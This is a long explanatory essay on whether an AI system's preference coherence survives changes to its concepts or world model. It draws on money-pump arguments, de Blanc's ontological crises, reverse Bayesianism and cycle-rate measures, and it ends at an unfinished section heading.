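# Does coherence pressure reset each time an AI system changes its world model?

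## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

In decision theory, an agent's preferences are coherent when they are consistent with one another, so that a single ranking or numerical scale can describe everything it chooses. Coherence pressure is any incentive or training signal that makes preferences more consistent. A common argument is that capable agents, including AI systems, face this pressure because inconsistent preferences lead them to lose things they want. The argument normally takes the agent's concepts as fixed. But agents that learn sometimes change their concepts, and it is not obvious whether they then keep most of their consistency or have to start over each time.

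Suppose an AI system buys stone for a carving workshop. It prefers jade to agate, agate to soapstone, and jade to soapstone, so its preferences are consistent. Then it learns that "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and it has to choose between stones it had never told apart. It chooses jadeite over nephrite because jadeite sells for more. It chooses nephrite over agate because it has always preferred jade to agate. And it chooses agate over jadeite because the carvers spoil fewer blocks of agate. Each choice has a reason, but together the three choices form a cycle.

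The buyer could have avoided this by giving both minerals jade's old place in the ranking. Whether real systems end up with circular rankings or let new categories inherit the old category's place is mostly an empirical question, but stating it precisely requires defining some terms.

### Preferences, utility and the money pump

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models' preferences, calls preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. They are transitive if an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. When preferences have both properties, we can assign each outcome x on a list a number U(x) so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. For the buyer before its discovery, these numbers could be 3 for jade,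 2 for agate and 1 for soapstone. They could also be 100, 7 and 2, because only the order matters.

Once chance comes in, the sizes of the numbers count too. A utility function in the full sense values a gamble L at the average of its outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability:

U(L) = Σ p(o) · U(o)

This requires two more conditions. Independence requires that the preference between two gambles stay the same when the same third possibility is mixed into both with the same probability. Continuity requires, roughly, that no outcome is so good or so bad that long enough odds cannot offset it. Mazeika and colleagues note that the formula combines an evaluative part, the utilities, with a descriptive part, the world model (what the agent has learned about how its environment works). A change in concepts causes trouble where these two parts meet, because U assigns numbers only to outcomes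 that the world model can describe.

The standard argument against circular preferences is the money pump. Suppose the stone buyer owns a block of jadeite and will pay $20 for any swap to a stone it prefers. A dealer trades it agate for the jadeite, then nephrite for the agate, then jadeite for the nephrite, charging $20 each time. The buyer ends up with the block it started with and has lost $60. The prices come from Johan E. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), in which a dean sells a new professor's job contract back to them in the same way.

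One objection is that a buyer who knows the dealer's plan would foresee that taking the nephrite leads to paying for jadeite. It would refuse the second swap and keep the agate, which it prefers to its original jadeite. Gustafsson accepts this and rearranges the offers. The dealer first asks for $20 to go away. If the buyer refuses, the dealer will offer nephrite for the jadeite, and if the buyer refuses that too, agate for the jadeite. The buyer reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would accept the agate. The middle offer is therefore a choice between nephrite and agate, and it would take the nephrite. That makes the first offer a choice between nephrite and its own jadeite minus $20. If it prefers jadeite to nephrite by more than $20, it pays. Because it looks ahead, the buyer pays for a stone it already owned and could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

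Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences constant from the first offer to the last, so his argument doesn't apply to an agent whose preferences change partway through because its concepts changed. He also presents it as an argument about what rationality requires, and doesn't mean it to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to do harm. The argument alone therefore can't support a claim about what training or experience will do to an actual system.

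Having incomplete preferences is different from being indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between an apple and an orange will prefer the apple if a small bonus is added to it, but an agent that cannot compare the two may still have no preference. A change of concepts could easily leave gaps of this kind. If the buyer had only become unable to compare jadeite with nephrite, its preferences would have become incomplete but not circular. Experiments that force a choice between two options hide these gaps, because the agent must pick one, and arbitrary picks can form circles.

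### Coherence pressure as an incentive

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) is most useful on the step from "inconsistency can leave an agent worse off" to "agents will become consistent". Katja Grace was answering an objection from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. He had pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so coherence seems to predict nothing about how an agent will behave. For example, a creature twitching on the ground maximises the function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else.

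Grace replies that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviours more probable than others. Finding a utility function that fits a series of acts also doesn't show that the agent is coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs that produce the acts. For example, an assistant might sign its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrade to $7 for added morning classes, and then accept $1 off for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and cannot attend the morning classes. Some strange utility function would fit these choices. But if the assistant just wants its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, it is giving money away by its own standards and has a reason to change, even if an observer could make the sequence look coherent.

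On this view the pressure can work by three routes: the agent may reform itself, the process that produces the agent may favour coherence, or coherent agents may outcompete the others. Grace leaves open how strong each of these is. Humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. A companion page, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), gives four conditions for an agent to reform itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency; the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to bother with; the prospect of loss must move it towards coherence, when it could instead conclude that losing the money was fine because each trade was a good one; and it must be able to change its own preferences. The page says the pressure may be so weak "as to be often irrelevant".

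Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* makes the stronger claim that sufficiently strong and general optimisation should remove any violation of coherence that a human could predict. The claim covers only violations that are easy to find, and it assumes that the optimisation has had time to act, which may not be true for an agent that has only just revised its concepts.

In an AI system made by training, there are four places for such pressure to act.

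The most basic idea behind the question is the training loss, the number that training adjusts the network to reduce. For a language model, the loss at first measures how badly the model predicts text. People who disagree with one another wrote that text, and a model lowers its loss by predicting their disagreement, so any pressure towards one consistent set of preferences is indirect. The essay *Agency and Coherence* argues that training a model without other agents around puts some pressure on it to be coherent, but less than an environment full of agents ready to exploit it would.

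Reinforcement learning, in which the system acts and receives a score, can penalize waste directly. A buyer that spends $60 to end up where it began scores worse than one that does nothing. But training penalizes only the loops that the training environment contains.

Developers can also train for consistency deliberately. Mazeika and colleagues did something similar when they fine-tuned a small Llama model on 10,196 questions, each a choice between two outcomes, to bring its choice probabilities closer to the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. They aimed to change the model's preferences rather than make them more consistent, but the same method would apply coherence pressure directly if the target answers came from a single ranking.

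The last pressure toward coherence is the system's own reasoning, since it may notice that it has gone in a circle and decide to stop. This can continue after training ends, when the other three pressures stop unless a developer trains the system again. The timing of a change in concepts therefore matters. If the change happens early in training, all the later training is available to repair the damage, but if it happens in the middle of a conversation, the system has only its own reasoning.

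### Learning a fact and changing a concept

Most learning doesn't threaten coherence. Suppose the buyer, before it knew about the two minerals, thought that a jade block had a 60% chance of becoming a carving worth $300 and a 40% chance of cracking and being worth nothing. If it values money in proportion to the amount, the block is worth $180 to it, and it prefers the block to a piece of agate worth a sure $150. Then it learns from new records that the chance of cracking is 55%. The jade block is now worth $135 to it, so it switches to agate. The buyer's choice changed because its probabilities changed, while its utility function stayed the same.

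The discovery that jade is two minerals changes the agent's concepts, not just its probabilities. "A jade carving" no longer refers to a single outcome, and the old utility function has no number for a nephrite carving. Belief updating changes the probabilities over a fixed set of outcomes O, whereas conceptual revision replaces O with a new set O′. The utilities defined on O do not apply to O′ until the agent has some rule for translating them. Writers on AI safety call the extreme form of this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of concepts used to express a world model. The agent's options can also overlap, as "jade" and "jadeite" do, but preferences are usually defined over mutually exclusive alternatives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

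Which kind of learning occurs depends on what the agent could already represent. If the buyer had already suspected that jade might be two minerals and decided how much it would value each, the discovery would have been an ordinary update. The two kinds are even harder to tell apart in a neural network. Researchers can measure whether the network's internal activations for the same input have changed, but this representational change may not amount to a new concept.

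Coherence pressure is also distinct from the coherence it produces. Coherence is a condition of an agent's preferences at a given time, and pressure is one of the things that can bring it about. A revision could destroy the buyer's consistency and leave every source of pressure in place. It might even increase the pressure. A dealer can't exploit a perfectly coherent buyer, but a buyer with more circles in its preferences has more ways to lose money, and so there are more occasions for a training signal or its own reasoning to correct it.

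The pressure to become coherent can also disappear while the incoherence remains. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* defends the old objection that an agent can escape exploitation without resolving its cyclic preferences. The stone buyer could adopt a rule never to trade with that dealer again. It would stop losing money and no longer have an incentive to reform its preferences, which would still be cyclic.

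"Does coherence pressure reset?" combines two questions, whether the consistency an agent has already achieved survives a revision of its world model and whether whatever produced that consistency still acts afterwards. An agent could lose nearly all its consistency at each revision and recover it quickly every time, or lose a little each time and never get it back.

### Three hypotheses and how to tell them apart

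According to the reset hypothesis, conceptual revision destroys most of the coherence gained before it, because that coherence consists of many local repairs made in terms of the old concepts, and the repairs no longer apply once those concepts are gone. According to the carry-over hypothesis, most coherence survives, and the damage is limited to the concepts that changed. The buyer would be confused about jadeite and nephrite but as clear as before about agate and soapstone. According to the unification hypothesis, revision itself makes preferences more coherent, because new concepts bring scattered values under fewer principles. A buyer that acquired the concept of expected profit per block could combine sale price, breakage and the cost of stone in one figure, which would remove the circular preferences that came from weighing them separately.

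Each hypothesis predicts a different curve of inconsistency over time.

| Hypothesis | Inconsistency at the revision | Choices that do not involve the changed concepts | Recovery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | jumps back towards its starting level | become inconsistent too | about as slow as the first time |
| Carry-over | rises a little | stay as they were | quick, with little to repair |
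| Unification | falls | stay the same or improve | none needed |

Over several revisions, reset gives a sawtooth, carry-over a decline with small bumps, and unification a staircase going down.

Drawing such a curve requires a measure of inconsistency. The most common is the cycle rate, which is how often the pairwise choices among three random options form a circle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. The statisticians Kendall and Smith proposed counting such circles in 1940. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the cycle rate for language models that must carry out the tasks they choose.

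An agent that decides every comparison by a fair coin flip produces cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight equally likely patterns of choice for each triple are cycles, one in each direction. With many options, this is also close to the highest possible rate. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the maximum falls towards a quarter as the number of options grows, and its formula gives 27.6% for 30 options. A cycle rate of 20% is therefore high, close to what random choices would produce.

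We can also interpret the numbers by imagining an agent that has one hidden ranking, follows it in each comparison with probability p, and otherwise goes against it. Its cycle rate is p(1 − p), which follows from a calculation in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026). A cycle rate of 20% corresponds to following the ranking about 72% of the time, and a rate of 5% to about 95%.

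With the cycle rate in hand, one can express the size of a reset as a single number. The following index is a homemade illustration, not a measure from the literature:

reset index = (rise in cycle rate at the revision) ÷ (fall achieved before it)

Suppose training has cut an agent's cycle rate from 20% to 5%, a fall of 15 points, and the agent then revises its concepts. If the rate jumps to 17%, it has regained 12 of the 15 points, so the index is 0.8, which is near a full reset. A rise to 8% gives 3/15, or 0.2, which fits carry-over. If the rate drops to 3%, the index is negative, as unification predicts, at about −0.13.

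Small measurement errors can distort the index. If the rate had fallen only from 6% to 5% beforehand, a random one-point rise would register as a complete reset. Ordinary error bars are also too narrow for cycle rates, because triples that share an option are not independent. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya give a method for computing valid error bars.

A bigger problem is that an average over all triples can make local damage look general. Suppose there are 30 options with a cycle rate of 5% throughout, and a revision turns every comparison involving one of them into a coin flip. That option appears in a tenth of all triples, so the overall rate rises to about 7%, and the index is 0.13. If the revision does the same to ten of the 30 options, nearly three quarters of all triples contain at least one of them, so the overall rate rises to about 19%, and the index is 0.96. That index suggests a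 reset, but choices among the other twenty options are as consistent as before, which is carry-over by definition. A serious test would compute the index separately for triples that contain no changed concept.

New concepts can also change what there is to measure. When one option splits into two, the new options may be nearly equal in value, and noisy choosers produce most of their preference cycles among near-equal options. The cycle rate can then rise even though the agent is no noisier. New concepts can also make an agent look more consistent. A buyer that sometimes chose jade over agate and sometimes agate over jade would look inconsistent to anyone who recorded only "jade", but consistent to someone who recorded which mineral was on offer. Gustafsson discusses the general problem: if outcomes may be described as finely as one likes, every apparent violation of rationality disappears.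 The options and their wording should therefore stay the same before and after the revision wherever possible, and newly split options should be counted separately.

A low cycle rate is only weak evidence that a model's choices fit a single ranking. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) reports simulations in which Kendall and Smith's test, which counts cycles, had limited power to detect that a set of comparisons did not fit one scale. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests the usual assumption that cycles in a model's choices are random noise around a single ranking, and rejects it for every model and dataset examined. The test uses a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model chooses jadeite over nephrite 70% of the time and nephrite over agate 80% of the time, it should choose jadeite over agate at least 80%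 of the time. A rate of 60% breaks the condition even though the majority choices form no cycle. The cycle rate could therefore understate the damage from a revision that left a model switching between two rankings.

The cycle rate also doesn't measure which values an agent has. Pokharel and colleagues describe a chooser that draws a new random ranking for each run and follows it without error. It never produces a cycle within a run, but its preferences in one run are unrelated to those in the next. A revision could likewise replace one consistent ranking with a very different one that is also consistent. The agent would still be coherent even though its values had changed, and only comparing the rankings before and after the revision would show the change.

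The speed of recovery provides evidence beyond the size of the jump. Suppose the agent needed 10,000 training steps to get from 20% to 5% the first time, went back to 20% at the revision, and then needed 2,000 steps to reach 5% again. The index would be 1, which indicates a total reset, but the faster second recovery would be evidence against one, because something useful must have survived the revision. That could be coherence in the preferences themselves, a general skill at spotting conflicts, or greater ability, since a more capable learner may repair anything faster. Separating these explanations would require a comparison model of equal ability that had the new concepts from the beginning and had never been trained towards consistency in the old ones.

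## What happens to a preference ordering when its concepts are replaced

An agent that has replaced its concepts needs some rule for translating its old preferences into the new concepts. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) works out such a rule for simple agents. It describes an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent's utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything in its model.

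One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, because the set of possible readings stays the same whatever the agent learns. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a reading is only a proxy for that. He therefore looks for a way to translate the utilities themselves.

### De Blanc's translation map

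De Blanc considers models with a finite number of states. For each action, a table T gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent has a utility U for every state of its old model, O₀, but it now believes a new model, O₁. The translation map φ assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

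(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o)

A new state that corresponds half to an old state worth 10 and half to an old state worth 20 is therefore worth 15.

To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps lets either model simulate the other. Take a state in the new model, translate it into old states, work out what an action would do there, and translate the result back. The answer should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold starting from the old model, and translated states should give the same sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to what is likely under P. He then searches for the maps that make the total smallest:

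Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The sums run over the actions x. De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which doesn't fit the sizes of the tables, so this version follows his description in words. The total doesn't include the utilities, because de Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models.

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It found several local optima. The best map from ten runs matches the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one and splits the middle square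 almost evenly between the old second and third squares. The last column below adds a second set of old utilities, 0, 1, 2 and 3, to show the effect of the split.

| New square | Old squares it corresponds to | Utility if the old ones were 0, 0, 0, 1 | Utility if the old ones were 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
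| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. But the fit isn't perfect, because no map can make a corridor of four squares behave exactly like one of five. If the agent moves right from the new middle square, it is certain to land on square 4 in the new model. Mapping to the old model and back gives square 4 a probability of only about 36%, with about 50% on square 5 and 14% on square 3. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models.

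### One complete map cannot create a cycle

Once every new state has a number, the agent's preferences among new states cannot form a cycle. This is true however badly the map φ fits, even if it was chosen at random. So an agent that had a utility function before the revision and translates all of it through one map has a utility function afterwards.

That function may still be the wrong one. Suppose the old utilities were 0, 0, 1, 0, so the agent wanted to stand on the third of the four squares. That square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, these are different squares. De Blanc's map gives square 4 a utility of 1 and square 3 a utility of about 0.5, so the agent goes to square 4. If its designers wanted it two steps from a door at the left end, it is now in the wrong place, even though its preferences are coherent.

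De Blanc's search always returns some map, even if the old concept has no good counterpart. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that a translation must exist under certain conditions. Suppose any chip from a block of stone is enough to show whether the block is jade. Suppose also that once the buyer knows the block's mineral, which is the new concept, one chip gives no further information about another. Then the mineral must determine whether the block is jade, because it determines anything that two chips both reveal. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. However, many concepts don't meet these conditions, and a translated concept isn't yet a translated value. The buyer can know that nephrite counts as jade and still not know whether to value nephrite as it used to value jade.

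### How inconsistency gets in

If a coherent agent stays coherent when it translates all its utilities with a single map, one that becomes inconsistent must have done something else. It may have translated only some of its utilities, used different maps on different occasions, or kept some old choices without translating them.

Partial translation can make preferences much less coherent. Suppose the corridor agent has the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 for squares 1, 2, 4 and 5 but no utility for the middle square, and it flips a coin whenever it has to compare that square with another. Six of the ten triples of squares include the middle one. Each of these forms a cycle if the middle square loses to the worse of the other two and beats the better one, which happens with probability one quarter. One untranslated square out of five therefore gives an expected cycle rate of 15%.

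Switching between two maps can produce cyclic preferences even without randomness. Suppose the old squares 1 to 4 had utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the middle square, new square 3, is treated as old square 2 by one map and as old square 3 by the other. New square 2 also carries a bonus of 0.2, and new square 3 a bonus of 0.1. With the first map, the agent prefers new square 2 (1.2) to new square 3 (1.1). With the second, it prefers new square 3 (2.1) to new square 4 (2.0). With either map, it prefers new square 4 (2.0) to new square 2 (1.2). If it uses the first map for the first comparison and the second map for the next, its preferences form a cycle and it is open to a money pump, even though each map alone gives a consistent ordering.

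The stone buyer still preferred nephrite to agate out of habit, but it made its other two choices afresh. Similarly, a language model that has learned a new fact could keep giving some answers that depend on the old one.

Cycles can also arise when one old score splits into several features. Suppose the buyer used to give each block a single score for quality, and blocks x, y and z all scored 2. It then learns that quality consists of colour, toughness and size, and scores each separately:

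| Block | Colour | Toughness | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the buyer compares x with y on colour, y with z on toughness and z with x on size, the first item in each pair wins by 3 to 2. The buyer therefore prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

A buyer can have circular preferences even if it never switches features and uses the same rule every time. Suppose it always takes the block that is better on more features. Block x beats y on colour and size, y beats z on colour and toughness, and z beats x on toughness and size. Condorcet's paradox in voting has the same pattern, where a majority prefers each of three candidates to the next in a circle. The cycle arises because the rule compares blocks in pairs and never gives each block a total score.

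To estimate how much inconsistency such rules could cause, suppose that three features each rank the options in an independent random order, with no ties. A buyer that counts features would then have cycles in 1 in 18 triples of options (5.6%), and a buyer that picks one feature at random for each pair would have them in 1 in 6 (16.7%). Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Real features usually go together somewhat, which would lower the first two figures. But an agent with a reason for every choice could still look nearly as inconsistent as one choosing at random.

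An agent that can add up scores can easily remove the cycle. With weights of 0.5 for colour, 0.3 for toughness and 0.2 for size, x is worth 2.2, y 2.1 and z 1.7. Three weights are enough to order all 435 pairs of thirty blocks, so recovery after a split might be much faster than the original learning, if the original learning had to correct choices one pair at a time.

### Reverse Bayesianism

De Blanc's method transfers values between two finished models. Decision theorists have separately studied what should happen to beliefs and preferences when an agent becomes aware of possibilities it had never considered. Economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø gave the best-known answer in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013).

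They build an agent's possible states from the acts and consequences it knows about. Suppose the stone buyer can order a block from quarry A or quarry B, and any block either becomes a carving or cracks. A state specifies what each order would lead to, so there are four states. If the buyer discovers that polishing can also stain a block, each order has three possible consequences and there are nine states. If the buyer instead discovers a third quarry, there are eight states, because each old state splits in two depending on whether a block from the third quarry would become a carving or crack.

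Karni and Vierø assume that preferences at each level of awareness satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. They also assume that replacing a consequence with a better one, in a state the agent considers possible, makes an act better, and that the agent prefers some acts to others.

Three further axioms link one level to the next. The first requires the agent to keep its ranking of gambles over the old consequences. The second applies when the agent discovers a new consequence, and requires it to keep its ranking of any two acts that have the same results in all the new states. The third applies when the agent discovers a new act, which splits the old states into finer ones. If two acts differ in only two old states, the agent must rank them the same way after those two states are replaced by groups of finer states.

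From these axioms Karni and Vierø prove that the old utilities stay the same and that the ratios between the probabilities of old states do too. If π is the old probability and π* the new one, then for any two old states s and s′:

π(s) / π(s′) = π*(s) / π*(s′)

They call this reverse Bayesianism. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some states, and the others share their probability in proportion. Here the new states take probability from the old ones, again in proportion. Suppose the buyer gives the five states that involve staining a total probability of 0.20:

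| State (quarry A, quarry B) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| carving, carving | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| carving, cracked | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| cracked, carving | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| cracked, cracked | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| any state with a stained block | – | 0.20 |

The old states remain in the ratio 4:3:2:1. If the buyer had discovered the third quarry instead, the first state might have split into two with probabilities 0.25 and 0.15, which still add up to 0.40. The theory doesn't determine the 0.20 in the first case or the division into 0.25 and 0.15 in the second.

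This freedom affects choices. Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a comment on the original article, show that when new consequences appear, the model permits arbitrary reversals of preference between the available actions. Suppose the buyer values a carving at $300 and a cracked block at nothing, so that ordering from quarry A is at first worth $210 and ordering from quarry B $180. Let a stained block be worth $50. If the whole 0.20 goes to the state in which A's block stains and B's becomes a carving, A falls to $178 and B rises to $204. If it goes to the state in which B's block stains and A's becomes a carving, A rises to $228 and B falls to $154. A buyer who assigns the probability either way obeys every axiom, so even many changed choices after a conceptual revision don't show that coherence has been lost.

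Karni and Vierø show that an agent can be fully coherent before and after a discovery and still keep much of its old outlook. They don't show that coherence survives the discovery, because they too assume it at every level. Their model also leaves the old states possible after a discovery, whereas the corridor agent had to give up all its old states. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the result to discoveries of new consequences that rule out some of the old states, which is closer to the corridor agent's case.

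### Objections to keeping the ratios

In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Anna Mahtani (2020) objects to a more general version of the rule, which covers overlapping propositions as well as separate states. Suppose you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give probability 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, you also give 0.5 to "a tenant is singing". Then you realize there may be another tenant. If "Bob" and "a tenant" must stay in the ratio 1:1, the other tenant gets probability zero, however likely you think it is that one exists. It seems more sensible to keep Bob and the landlord equal, for example at 0.4 each, and give the other tenant 0.2, which raises the probability that a tenant is singing to 0.6.

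Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin. You give heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should stay equally probable, and only the lion should lose probability. The two cases have the same formal structure, but in the first you should keep the ratio between the probabilities of the landlord and Bob, and in the second the ratio between those of heads and tails. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule can give the right answer in both. She thinks the answer depends on attitudes you already held unconsciously towards the possibility you hadn't considered.

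Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that a theory must treat such cases in two separate steps, first specifying how the agent's set of possibilities changes and only then how beliefs should extend to the new set. De Blanc's method similarly finds the map before dealing with the utilities.

Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson also reject reverse Bayesianism as a general requirement. In an example from *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, you are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and then realise that the difficulty of its language matters too. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and so probably chose a film in easy language, which you associate with thrillers. Suppose you began at 0.5 for each genre. If you now give easy language a probability of 0.8, and think that 70% of easy films but only 30% of difficult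 ones are thrillers, the probability of a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The ratio of thriller to comedy has changed from 1:1 to about 1.6:1 without any irrationality on your part.

Steele and Stefánsson trace the problem to the lack of a clear boundary between the beliefs that a new concept affects and those that it doesn't. They still expect the ratio between the probabilities of two propositions to hold when the discovery is no evidence for one over the other. The lack of a boundary is a difficulty for any version of the carry-over hypothesis that takes the list of affected concepts as given, because beliefs about a concept can change even when the concept itself doesn't, as happened with "thriller" and "comedy".

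One could avoid all this by supposing that the agent always had a category for "something else", which the discovery merely divides up. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) defends standard Bayesianism this way, treating every growth in awareness as a refinement. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a category whose contents it cannot describe. Preferences raise a further difficulty, because the agent would need a utility for "something else" before knowing what it contained.

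### Sure-loss arguments across a growth in awareness

A sure-loss argument shows that an agent with particular beliefs would accept bets that together lose money however things turn out. Philosophers use such arguments to defend the standard rule for learning from evidence. If these arguments also worked when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, the agent could avoid a sure loss only if its new preferences were suitably related to its old ones.

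In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Richard Pettigrew (2022) takes six arguments for the standard rule for updating beliefs, three about practical gains and losses and three about accuracy, and applies them to cases where an agent's awareness grows. He finds that they hardly constrain how its beliefs should change. David Lewis's sure-loss argument, for example, requires only that the agent's present beliefs be a weighted average of the beliefs it might come to have under its plan for revising them.

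That requirement is very weak. Suppose you think your friend Jan is equally likely to be on the political left or right. You plan to raise the probability that Jan is on the right to 7/12 if you come to distinguish socialists from communists, and to lower it to 5/12 if you come to distinguish two kinds of conservative. Neither change makes much sense, but the two probabilities average to 1/2, so no set of bets can guarantee you a loss. For any change of belief, some opposite change would balance it. You also couldn't consciously make such a plan, because you would already be aware of any specific new distinction you thought of.

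Two of the other arguments do require the agent to keep its old probabilities when a possibility splits, but Pettigrew thinks they apply only while the agent still trusts its old beliefs. A new concept can give it good reason to stop trusting them. If you gave a probability of one third each to Jan being liberal, centrist or conservative, and then learned that there are two kinds of liberal, you might reasonably give each of the four positions a quarter, because that is how you would have started if you had known about all four.

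Bets can still put pressure on an agent after it becomes aware of new possibilities. Suppose you hadn't considered that Jan might be a leftist, and you gave each of the three other positions a probability of 1/3. You would pay £1 for each of three bets, where each bet pays £3 if Jan holds a particular one of those positions. This looks harmless at first, because one bet seems certain to pay and return your £3. Once you realise that Jan might be a leftist, you can see that you would lose £3 if he is, and that you can't gain in any case. The possible loss gives you a reason to revise your beliefs, but it doesn't require the new ones to resemble the old.

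The risk of exploitation can even give an agent a reason not to revise its world model. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post on agents that commit themselves to plans in advance, uses the game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to swerve. Alice has committed herself never to swerve, and her opponent can predict what she will do, so normally the opponent swerves. But suppose the opponent refuses, and this makes Alice think for the first time that she may be facing a madman who never swerves. If she finds that likely enough, she will drop her commitment and swerve. A sane opponent who foresees this can win by refusing to swerve in order to give her the idea. Alice could protect herself by ignoring the new possibility, but then she would crash into any real madman. The post shows that an agent whose awareness grows cannot in general both follow the plan it now thinks would have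 been best from the start and be safe from this kind of exploitation. It recommends following that plan, even though others can sometimes exploit an agent that does.

### What each hypothesis needs

A reset happens only if translation fails for a large share of the agent's options. This could happen if the changed concept figured in most of the agent's preferences, or if the agent lost confidence in its old outlook as a whole. Pettigrew thinks that sceptical hypotheses can cause such a loss of confidence. Someone who first considers that the external world may be an illusion might stop relying on any of their earlier beliefs. He regards such cases as rare. Learning that Jan may be a leftist should make you reconsider your beliefs about Jan's politics, but not about what you had for breakfast.

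That supports carry-over only as a description of what usually happens. No theorem here requires an agent to translate its values completely, and no sure-loss argument shows that an agent will lose by failing to. The formal results do help specify what carry-over should look like. Steele and Stefánsson's film example shows that beliefs about apparently unrelated things may change, and Chambers and Hayashi show that choices may reverse. Neither counts against the hypothesis as long as the new choices are consistent with one another.

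Translating an agent's preferences into new concepts cannot by itself unify them. De Blanc begins with an agent that already has a utility function, so its preferences contain no cycles. An agent whose old preferences contained a cycle would have no utility function to translate. It could still compare new states by matching each to one old state and repeating its old choices, but three new states that matched the three members of an old cycle would then form a cycle too. To become more consistent, the agent has to evaluate its options in a new way, for example by bringing many values under fewer principles, which some writers call value systematization.

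London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give one reason to expect an agent to benefit from making new distinctions. They assume that an agent's current value for an option equals the value it expects to give that option after closer thought. Suppose the buyer values jade at 10. It expects that on reflection it will value one of the two equally common minerals at 14 and the other at 6, but it doesn't know which. The average is still 10, but once the buyer can tell the minerals apart, it can choose the one worth 14. London and Mohseni prove that making such distinctions has a positive expected value if it uses no resources and the agent thinks the finer options may differ in value. If each distinction uses resources and later ones bring smaller gains, the agent should stop when the expected gain is worth less than the resources needed.

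London and Mohseni also show that new distinctions can settle conflicts between values. Suppose ordering jade is better for profit and ordering agate is better for the carvers' safety. If the buyer then distinguishes kinds of jade and finds one that is both more profitable and safer than agate, it can order that kind without fixing a rate of exchange between profit and safety. They prove that this happens with some positive probability, provided the agent doesn't rule it out in advance, but not that it is likely. Their agent is also coherent about each value from the start. Splitting quality into three features didn't settle the choice among blocks x, y and z, because no block was at least as good as the others on every feature. The buyer still had to decide how much each feature should count.

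## Arguments that new concepts scatter, preserve or unify values

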